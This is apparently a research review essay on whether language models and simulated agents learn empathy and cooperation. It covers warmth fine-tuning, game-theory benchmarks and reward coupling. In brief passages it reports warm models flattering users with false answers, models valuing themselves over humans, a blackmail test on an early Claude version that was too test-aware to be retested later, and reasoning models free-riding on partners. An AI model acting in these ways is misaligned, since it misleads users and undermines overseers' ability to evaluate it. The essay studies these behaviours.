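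Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar problem with fine-tuning. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

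The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.43. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 when they stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of the hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response".

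Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that training for warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the damage. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge.

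Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm versions. The table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points. The honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

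| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm replies | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm replies | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | -14 | +2 | +1 | -3 | -27 | -23 |
| Common misconceptions | -9 | -9 | -9 | -6 | -3 | -2 |
| Honesty under pressure | -16 | -8 | +32 | +34 | -26 | -11 |
| Trivia | -2 | -6 | -5 | -9 | -14 | -5 |

In nine of these twelve comparisons, the model trained on the original replies did as badly as the one trained on warm replies, or worse. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions. They are right that warmth doesn't account for all of a warm model's losses. But the mismatch doesn't explain why Ibrahim's cold models held up after training on the same kind of conversation. Those models were larger, which may have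 made them harder to damage.

Another of Shi's experiments offers some support for Ibrahim. Most of the losses disappeared when the researchers trained the models on a smaller set that resembled the test questions. They made one version with only warm replies and another with replies suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm toward false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On the honesty test, the all-warm version changed the three models' scores by -23, -9 and -13 points, and the varied version by -8, +20 and -6. Both versions used the same user prompts, so a mismatch with the test can't easily explain the gap. However, the models may have learned honesty as well as tone from the firm replies.

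The steering results also count against blaming the training data alone, because Anthropic's researchers made Claude more sycophantic without any fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and error may come from human writing, in which people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learns warmth from such writing could also learn to tell white lies. A comforting falsehood about chest pain isn't prosocial behaviour when judged by its effect on the user.

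### The case for an explicit mechanism

*LLMs Should Incorporate Explicit Mechanisms for Human Empathy* (You, Huang and Yu, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual training leaves models poor at empathy even when they follow every policy. It defines empathy as the ability to model and respond to people's perspectives while preserving their intention, feeling and context. It identifies four recurring failures: sentiment attenuation, empathic granularity mismatch, conflict avoidance and linguistic distancing.

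Suppose a woman asks a model to tidy up a complaint to a hospital. She has written that staff left her mother on a trolley in a corridor for nine hours and that nobody would even look at her. The model turns this into "There were some concerns regarding waiting times." The new version weakens her anger, drops the details that mattered to her, and no longer mentions her or blames anyone. It could still score well for grammar and politeness.

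*LLMs Should Incorporate Explicit Mechanisms for Human Empathy* attributes such failures to prevailing training and alignment practices, and reports analyses in which strong benchmark scores hide them. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its base model is at least consistent with this, since post-training made several strongly expressive emotions less active. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) found that models' failures cluster in particular emotional skills. For example, models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. The study's explanation is that people often spell out a grievance in writing, while resistance depends on rank and saving face, which a dialogue out of context doesn't show.

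These findings are a good reason to test for empathy more carefully, but a weaker reason to add a mechanism for it. If post-training flattens how models portray people's feelings, changing the post-training might be enough. If the training text leaves out the social setting, adding text that includes it might help, as the study of emotional skills recommends. To support adding a mechanism, researchers would need to compare a model trained with the new objective against one given the same amount of ordinary training on equally good examples.

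The word "mechanism" may also suggest more than the paper proposes. Xiaoxing You and colleagues want empathy-aware objectives, benchmarks and training signals, which would change how developers train and test a model but need not give it a new internal structure. Their definition also concerns a model's observable behaviour, so a model could satisfy it without the person's distress affecting its motivation. The experiments on warmth suggest that the remedy could also backfire, because a training signal that rewards replies that feel empathic could make conflict avoidance worse.

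### Would a caring character stay caring?

More capable models may have more consistent values, whether or not those values are good. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether a single utility function could explain a model's choices between possible outcomes. If it can, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function better. Some of the values they expressed were not benign, and in some cases a model valued itself over human beings.

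Greater coherence doesn't make a model kinder, since a person who always puts himself first is also consistent. But it makes the choice of character more important, because a capable model might apply a bad value as systematically as a good one. The study measured stated preferences, though, and a model might act differently when it faced a real choice. Newer training methods may also account for some of the trend.

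Some developers are relying on a model's caring character to persist. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will genuinely care about people. Sceptics compare such a model to an actor who moves in with a man whose mother is dying and learns to grieve exactly as he does. A doctor then offers a cure that would cost either of them all his savings. The son pays at once, but the actor, who was only playing a part, does not. Most conversations don't require a model to sacrifice anything in order to act caring, so on this view we can't yet tell whether it resembles the son or the actor. Sceptics add that human empathy came from evolution among relatives and from having similar brains, and that neither applies to an AI system.

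Those who think models can acquire empathy from text reply that an actor has a character of his own apart from the role. A base model can produce both kind and cruel characters, but there is no reason to think it is secretly one of them. If post-training selects a caring character, there may be no other character behind it. Traits can also generalise well beyond the training examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations, and kindness might generalise as broadly.

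The problem with this reply is that post-training both selects a character and rewards answers that people approve of. A model can get that approval by working out what people want to hear. In most conversations, this produces the same answer as caring about them would. The answers differ when helping someone means upsetting them, as it can when a vet treats a frightened dog. Researchers can already study a small example, the sad user with a false belief, and Ibrahim's warm models did worst in that kind of case.

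A faithful copy of a caring person might not be safe either, because people who are kind to their neighbours can behave very differently once nobody can stop them. If Claude's desperation works at all like human desperation, the model may have learned from human writing to panic when cornered as well as to comfort people.

Researchers could test some of this without giving a model real power. They could put it in an elaborate simulated world, let it gain control over the other characters, and watch whether it still looks after them when it no longer needs their approval. The model would have to believe that the world was real, or at least act as though it did. Sofroniew and colleagues have already run into this problem. They ran their blackmail test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone.

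## Do models cooperate more as they grow more capable?

If concern for others comes with scale, more capable models should more often give something up for someone else. Social dilemma games are a convenient test because a player who cooperates passes up points. Researchers have tested dozens of language models in these games. Cooperation has risen in some model families and collapsed in others, and it's hard to say how much of either change is due to scale.

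*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten) and both players' previous moves. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence a model's choice. Opponents were either other models or simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

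The models were similarly good at coordination games, in which players mostly do well by anticipating each other's choices. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean. Cooperation varied far more. Across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Anticipating another player takes something like cognitive empathy, and nearly all the models had enough of it to play well, but it didn't determine whether they would give up points to cooperate.

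Affonso compares these figures with an average of about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. But people who play only once have no retaliation to fear, and the models mostly played ten rounds with the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Opus 4.6's rate is still above 56.1%, but by much less than it is above 37%.

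### Opposite trends

The small models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions. All the models in this table faced the same range of opponents.

| Model line | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

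Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as a fall from 50.3% to 1.5%. Those figures compare a Mini model with a Nano model, so some of the drop may come from the difference in size, but the Mini line alone fell almost as far.

The bigger models don't continue either trend consistently. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.2%, which Affonso takes as confirmation of Google's rise, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperated only 35.7% of the time. A business that upgraded its negotiating agent to the next version could have ended up with one that cooperated much more or much less often.

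Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, generation or reasoning ability does. This conclusion fits Anthropic best, since its four larger models all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%. OpenAI's eight models run from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that OpenAI or Google made a model does little to predict how it will play.

### The last round

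A model's average cooperation rate over ten rounds can hide why it cooperates. In the last round nobody can retaliate, so a selfish player defects. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it consistently, and typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round.

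Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. These two models seem to have cooperated as long as doing so could benefit them. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 55.6% to 56.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 58.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9% to 32.2%.

Affonso suggests that the steadier Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they write about fairness and mutual benefit even at the end of the game. But he allows that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction, and a player who forgets that the game is about to end behaves the same way as a generous one.

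Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. A player who valued the partner's points as much as its own would do better by cooperating even with a defector. Opus may have been withholding cooperation to get its partner to cooperate, but the pattern looks more like fair dealing than equal concern for both players. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection, so its partners did better by defecting.

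### Is it size?

An early result raised hopes that larger models would cooperate more. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models kept exhausting the resource despite good intentions.

Affonso also found that larger models cooperated more than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15.1% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and the full GPT-4.1 53.7%. GPT-5.4 was far more cooperative than GPT-5 Mini. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 percentage points less than the company's larger models. Affonso argues that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text, but that changes in training between generations can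 counteract this effect.

The comparison between small and large models is not like for like, however. The nine frontier models in the study, among them the larger Claude models and the full GPT-4.1, played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination. The sixteen smaller models also played each other, with five trials each. (The trial counts are a little untidy as well. The two designs should have produced about 57,900 trials, some 6,000 more than the reported total.)

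The choice of opponents matters because most of these models respond to what their partner does. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. But Opus's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's only 50%. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded as it usually does, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, shrinking the gap from about 32 points to about 17.

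This rough correction may go too far. Tit-for-tat cooperates more with a partner who cooperates, so some of the cooperation Opus received was a response to its own. Haiku also returned cooperation only 68.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Opus. Opus is probably still more cooperative than Haiku, but the difference could be much smaller than 30 points.

#### Separating size from training

Even if the opponents were identical, we couldn't attribute the remaining difference to size, because models within a generation can also differ in training. For instance, a developer may give its flagship more careful post-training, or teach a small model to imitate a large one.

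To separate the effects of size and training, a developer could train models of three sizes on the same text and give each size two kinds of post-training. Every model would play the same opponents under the same instructions. Size would be the likelier cause if the larger models cooperated more under both kinds of post-training, and training would be the likelier cause if cooperation depended on the kind of post-training at every size. If the larger models cooperated more under one kind and less under the other, scale would be strengthening whatever post-training had taught. The developer would need to repeat each training run, since the same recipe can produce different results. Testing the models before post-training would also show how much they had learned from text alone.

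The study closest to this experiment used much smaller models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, with their optional reasoning mode switched off. The sizes are given in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits the whole group.

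| | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| Share of points given in the last round of the public goods game | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The smallest model never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and gave everything in the public goods game. The largest did nearly the reverse. Either game alone would suggest a trend with size, but the two trends would run in opposite directions. Cooperation varied just as much between model generations. Qwen1.5 cooperated 7% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and Qwen2.5 100%, although both had about 7 billion parameters. All these models fit on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to frontier models, but they don't support a general rule that bigger models cooperate more.

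### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Models have also become more capable by learning to reason, or write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests how this affects cooperation in a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool. The game doubles the pool and splits it equally, so a player who contributes gets back only 50 of the 100 points, but the group as a whole gains.

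GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately, and in 33% when the researchers made it write 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half. The reasoning steps weren't entirely neutral, though. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a five-step plan that ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials per model in each game. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

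| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

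Cooperation fell in every pair. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is a single model with reasoning switched on or off, while the models in the other pairs also differ in their training. Claude had by far the smallest drop from a high starting point. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Reasoning can accompany a collapse in cooperation, but Claude's results show that it doesn't have to.

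In ten-round games with groups of four, the all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on, and everyone earned less. A reasoning model could therefore look like the better player to its owner while reducing the whole group's earnings.

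#### A game with rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* used a richer version of the public goods game, adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens for that round to contribute. The game multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. With all seven agents in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token given. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

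Among the models without reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players' 18.3. GPT-4o Mini contributed 14.88, DeepSeek V3 14.34 and GPT-4o 13.71. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed only 5.39 and o1-preview 9.24. In one round, o1-mini's output included the reasoning that it was in a group without sanctions, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

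The results for o3-mini complicate the paper's title. Its contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.28 tokens at the low setting to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. The high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, so the rise may not be reliable. The higher contributions also didn't make the agents better off. They punished more relative to how often they rewarded, and their average payoff fell from 43.71 tokens to 36.95, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed.

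#### Why other studies find less of an effect

Affonso found little difference in cooperation between models with and without a thinking mode. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%.

The number of rounds may explain some of this, since even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate when the game repeats. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly defected against extortionate partners and cooperated with generous ones, whereas ordinary models adjusted less. Even o1 cooperated more after playing with the generous GPT-4o for a while. So reasoning may make a model's cooperation more conditional, in which case it might not help a stranger who can never return the favor.

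*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change between generations. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with different reputations, strategies and facial expressions. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated more with partners whose faces showed joy at mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model. The newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on a partner's strategy and reputation, and used facial expressions more selectively. Some newer models kept cooperating to the end, while others consistently defected in the last round. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in scale, data and safety training, so reasoning may not explain the change.

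Their study is dated October 2026 but doesn't include the flagship models released from the middle of the year onward. The trend has reversed so often between versions that we can't reliably predict how those models would play.

### What the games measure

A model may defect because it is selfish or because it has misunderstood the game. De Melo and colleagues tested for misunderstanding with a *harmony game*, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does, so even a completely selfish player should cooperate. The newer models nearly always did, while the older ones were less reliable. Part of any rise in cooperation between generations could therefore come from understanding the game better rather than from valuing the partner's points more.

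Knowing game theory can also make a model cooperate less. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the best move, including in the last round. The largest Qwen3 model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in the last round of 32% of games. It seems to have learned from its training text that players defect at the end, and to have done so even though this lowered its score. A model that defects in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma may likewise be repeating the textbook answer.

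Li and Shirado's dictator game is some evidence that models that rarely cooperate are less selfish than their defection suggests. The model receives 100 points and may give any number of them to a partner who can do nothing in return. Gemini's Thinking version and DeepSeek R1 almost never cooperated in the other two games, but they gave away about 30 and 28 points in this one. That's close to the human average, and a player with no regard for the partner would have given nothing. However, giving away 28 points is easier than risking all 100 in the other games.

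Small changes to a game can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two options in the opposite order, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time when it was shown one past round and 25.3% when it was shown 80. Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate barely changed.

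Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every penalty in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best strategy unchanged, but cooperation still changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them they were selfish than when it told them they were cooperative. Han and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model.

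The wording of the games is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, measured over ten games, but it could explain a ten-point difference between two versions of a model. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and instructions but didn't do so at scale.

In one of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, two players can earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Each player earns 3 points when both cooperate, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets nothing. Taking turns would therefore earn each player an average of 3.5 points a round, but the study would record them as cooperating only half the time.

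### Cooperation at someone else's expense

All these games count only the players' points. Suppose two shops leave their pricing to AI agents, which cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. If both agents cooperate, each shop earns 3 points but their customers lose 5 in total, leaving a combined gain of 1 point. If both defect, each shop earns 1 point and the customers lose nothing, so the combined gain is 2. The customers are therefore better off when the agents defect. Affonso cites experiments in which simple learning programs learned to collude in this way although nobody had programmed them to.

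Games can include an outsider, but the usual designs reveal little about a model's concern for that outsider. In one of Li and Shirado's games, the model is told that player B took 30 points from player C, and that C lost 50 points as a result. The model can give up 6 points to take 30 from B. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. But C gets nothing back, so a model that cared only about C's points would have no reason to do this. A better test would let two models earn more by cooperating in a way that harms a bystander, and count how often they declined.

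## What happens when an agent's reward includes another agent's welfare?

A model that cooperates in a game may value its partner's points or may only expect something in return. In a small simulation, the designer knows which is true because they write the reward function. Yoshida and Man used a method called *homeostatic coupling*, which adds a partner's bodily need to an agent's own, so that relieving the partner is rewarding. They varied what the agents could see and watched which agents helped.

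### A reward for meeting needs

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps things like temperature and blood sugar within livable limits. Each simulated agent has an energy level and a *drive*, written *D*, which grows as its energy departs from the right level. The agent earns a reward when its drive falls:

reward = *β* × (*D* before − *D* after)

The constant *β* only sets the scale. A rise in drive lowers reward by as much as an equal fall raises it, so an agent can't gain by starving itself before a meal.

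For coupled agents, the drive has two parts:

*D* = *D*(self) + *w* × *D*(partner)

Yoshida and Man set the weight *w* at 0.5, so an agent's own hunger counted twice as much as its partner's. The agent couldn't gain overall by making its partner hungry and then feeding it.

They compared four kinds of agent:

| Condition | Can the agent see its partner's need? | Does that need count in its drive? |
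|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

The affective condition may seem odd, since the agent is affected by a need it can't see. The agent is like a mother whose son is travelling without a phone. She cares very much whether he is eating, but she can't find out.

### Sharing food

The simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to its partner, which has no actions of its own. Each agent is either fed or hungry. A fed agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it eats. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

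The drive is 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one, a difference of 2.94 before rounding. Consider a fed possessor with a hungry partner, looking only one step ahead. If the possessor eats, it stays fed. If it passes the food, it has a 10% risk of going hungry, which raises its drive by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on average. A selfish agent will therefore always eat. A coupled agent with *w* = 0.5 does better by passing, because it gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 from relieving its partner's hunger. Passing is better whenever *w* is more than 0.1, the possessor's risk of going hungry.

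At *w* = 0.5, by the same arithmetic, a hungry possessor should eat first, because its own relief is worth 2.94 and its partner's only 1.47. The possessor should also eat if both agents are fed.

The trained agents mostly behaved as this calculation suggests. The "none" and "cognitive" agents rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short because a fed partner that receives nothing goes hungry after ten steps on average, and the episode ends about ten steps later. The "affective" and "full" agents kept both parties alive through long episodes, which the researchers capped at 2,000 steps.

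The affective agent passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it. Under the one-step calculation, it should pass food once it estimates more than an 11% chance that the partner is hungry, which happens two steps after the partner's last meal. The full agent could see when its partner was hungry and passed food more selectively. Seeing the partner's hunger made helping more efficient, but did not lead to helping without the coupling.

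A selfish possessor has no reason to keep its partner alive, even though the partner's starvation ends the episode for both. The agent earns reward only when its drive falls, and a fed agent's drive can't fall any further, so it loses nothing if the episode stops.

#### Carrying food to a partner

In the second environment, the possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. Energy now varies continuously, and both too much and too little count as a need. In the third, both agents roam a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move, and an accident can disable a healthy one, so each may depend on the other to bring it food. Again, only the coupled agents learned to help. In one run, an agent collected a food pellet and carried it to its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

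The field is the only one of the three environments in which a partner could return the favour, but even there selfish agents have little to gain from a future rescue. An accident strikes a given agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discount rewards by 1% for every step of delay. Even allowing for accidents that happen early, a future rescue is worth only about 5% as much as an immediate one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether selfish agents would help when they could expect a prompt return.

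### Judging others by oneself

These agents received their partners' exact hunger levels from the simulator. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included only experiments of this kind. The 2025 version added an experiment in which the possessor sees only its partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that represents a face.

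A fixed network turns each agent's energy level into its expression. The possessor observes both its own energy level and expression, so it can learn to infer energy from expression. It then applies this *self-decoder* to its partner's expression and adds the estimated need to its own drive.

The method assumes that both agents express hunger in the same way, which holds here because Yoshida and Man gave them identical expression networks. If the agents expressed hunger differently, the decoder could be wrong. For example, a robot whose light turns green when its battery is full could misread a robot whose light turns green when its battery is low.

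The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, averaged over 20 trials, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Untrained decoder | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents were in effect letting their partners starve. Coupled agents with a trained decoder kept their partners alive six or seven times as long.

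The second row is surprising because an untrained decoder gives arbitrary estimates, yet coupled agents that used one still kept their partners alive for over 1,000 steps on average. Perhaps even an arbitrary estimate based on the partner's expression changes when the partner eats, so an agent trying to keep the estimate steady ends up delivering food. Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous energy levels are responsible, since they saw no such effect in the simpler food-sharing environment. A partner's long survival therefore doesn't prove that the agent understood what the partner needed.

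#### Swapping places with a cat

An older method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), relied on the same similarity. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. In the empathic version, the agent also estimates how good its situation would be if it swapped places with another agent. It then averages the two estimates, and a "selfishness" setting determines the weight of each.

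In one test, a robot shared a room with a wandering cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often. They also learned more slowly to survive, because a selfish robot could remove the only danger in the room by injuring the cat. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its owner than the one before. The two ended up closest to equal when the robot gave both parties' interests the same weight. A robot that gave its own interests only a quarter of the weight took fewer batteries than the human.

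This is close to Millidge's spillover, except that the designers make it permanent. The network evaluates the cat's situation using only what the robot has learned about its own injuries. Byrnes expects experience to correct the mistake, but this network never gets that experience, because hurting the cat doesn't teach the robot that being hurt is harmless.

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged that the method had serious limits. The program gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight, and the researchers wrote by hand the code for swapping places. Judging others by oneself also fails when their interests differ, since a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat will not.

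### How much concern is enough?

The threshold of 0.1 in the food-sharing example is low because a fed agent loses so little by helping. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a similar one-step game in which the possessor needs the meal too. The possessor starts with 0.55 energy and its partner with 0.20. If the possessor eats, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44. The meal raises either agent's energy by the same amount, and the possessor passes it only when the weight on its partner's need exceeds about 0.91.

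Sanyal's agent follows hand-written rules and doesn't learn. It chooses the plan that leads to the best predicted state for itself, so Sanyal could remove the coupling to its partner's welfare without changing anything else. When he did, the agent stopped helping. It also stopped when he replaced the partner's true energy with an incorrect value, so the agent was responding to its partner's actual need.

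He also gave the agent a longer task, in which it had to carry food along a corridor. When staying alive took little energy, a weight of 0.25 was enough for it to help. When he increased the energy needed to live and move and made food less nourishing, it never helped at any weight he tried, including 1. So an agent that helps in easy conditions may not help in hard ones, even if the weight stays the same.

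### Caring about someone who doesn't care back

A partner in these simulations may be helpless, but it never takes advantage of the agent. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed concern for others against partners who exploit it. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent judges each action by its expected free energy, *G*. Lower values are better, and *G* is lower when the agent expects to do better or learn more.

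An empathy parameter, *λ*, determines how much of the score comes from the partner's expected results:

*G*(social) = (1 − *λ*) × *G*(self) + *λ* × *G*(other)

At a weight of 0 the agent considers only itself, at 1 only its partner, and at 0.5 both equally. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points.

Apart from anything an agent might learn, the effect of *λ* follows from these points. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − *λ*), so cooperating is better when *λ* is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5 × *λ* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *λ* is above 0.2. Moderate concern, with *λ* between 0.2 and 0.4, is therefore perverse, because the agent's reward is higher if it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

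Two agents with the same parameter cooperated with each other in 19.5% of rounds at 0.3, 52.9% at 0.4, 82.9% at 0.5 and 99.1% at 0.7. Agents that could predict their partners but had a parameter of 0 stayed in mutual defection, which matches the food-sharing result.

An agent with a parameter of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. The paper's results section reports an exploitability of 1.00 and a payoff gap of -5.00, while its discussion reports 0.98 and -4.9. In a similar test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated.

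Cooperating with a defector was the right choice by the agent's own standard. A parameter of 0.6 counts the partner's points one and a half times as much as the agent's own, so cooperating with a defector is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting is worth only 1. Lowering the parameter to 0.5 wouldn't have changed the agent's choice, since cooperating is worth more at any value above 0.2.

In practice, the loss would often fall on someone else. Suppose a widow asks an AI agent to sell her house, and the agent cares about the buyer in this way. A buyer who pleads poverty might get the house for very little. The agent would be satisfied with the sale, but the widow would have far too little to live on.

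#### Would more foresight help?

The paper's first version, from February 2026, reported that planning further ahead made agents much less cooperative. With a parameter of 0.4, cooperation fell from 97.0% to 78.8% when agents looked three rounds ahead instead of one. But that version averaged each plan's score over the number of rounds, which makes an agent's choices more random. A revised version removed the averaging and changed how agents predict their partners' responses. With these changes, cooperation fell only from 52.9% to 46.1%.

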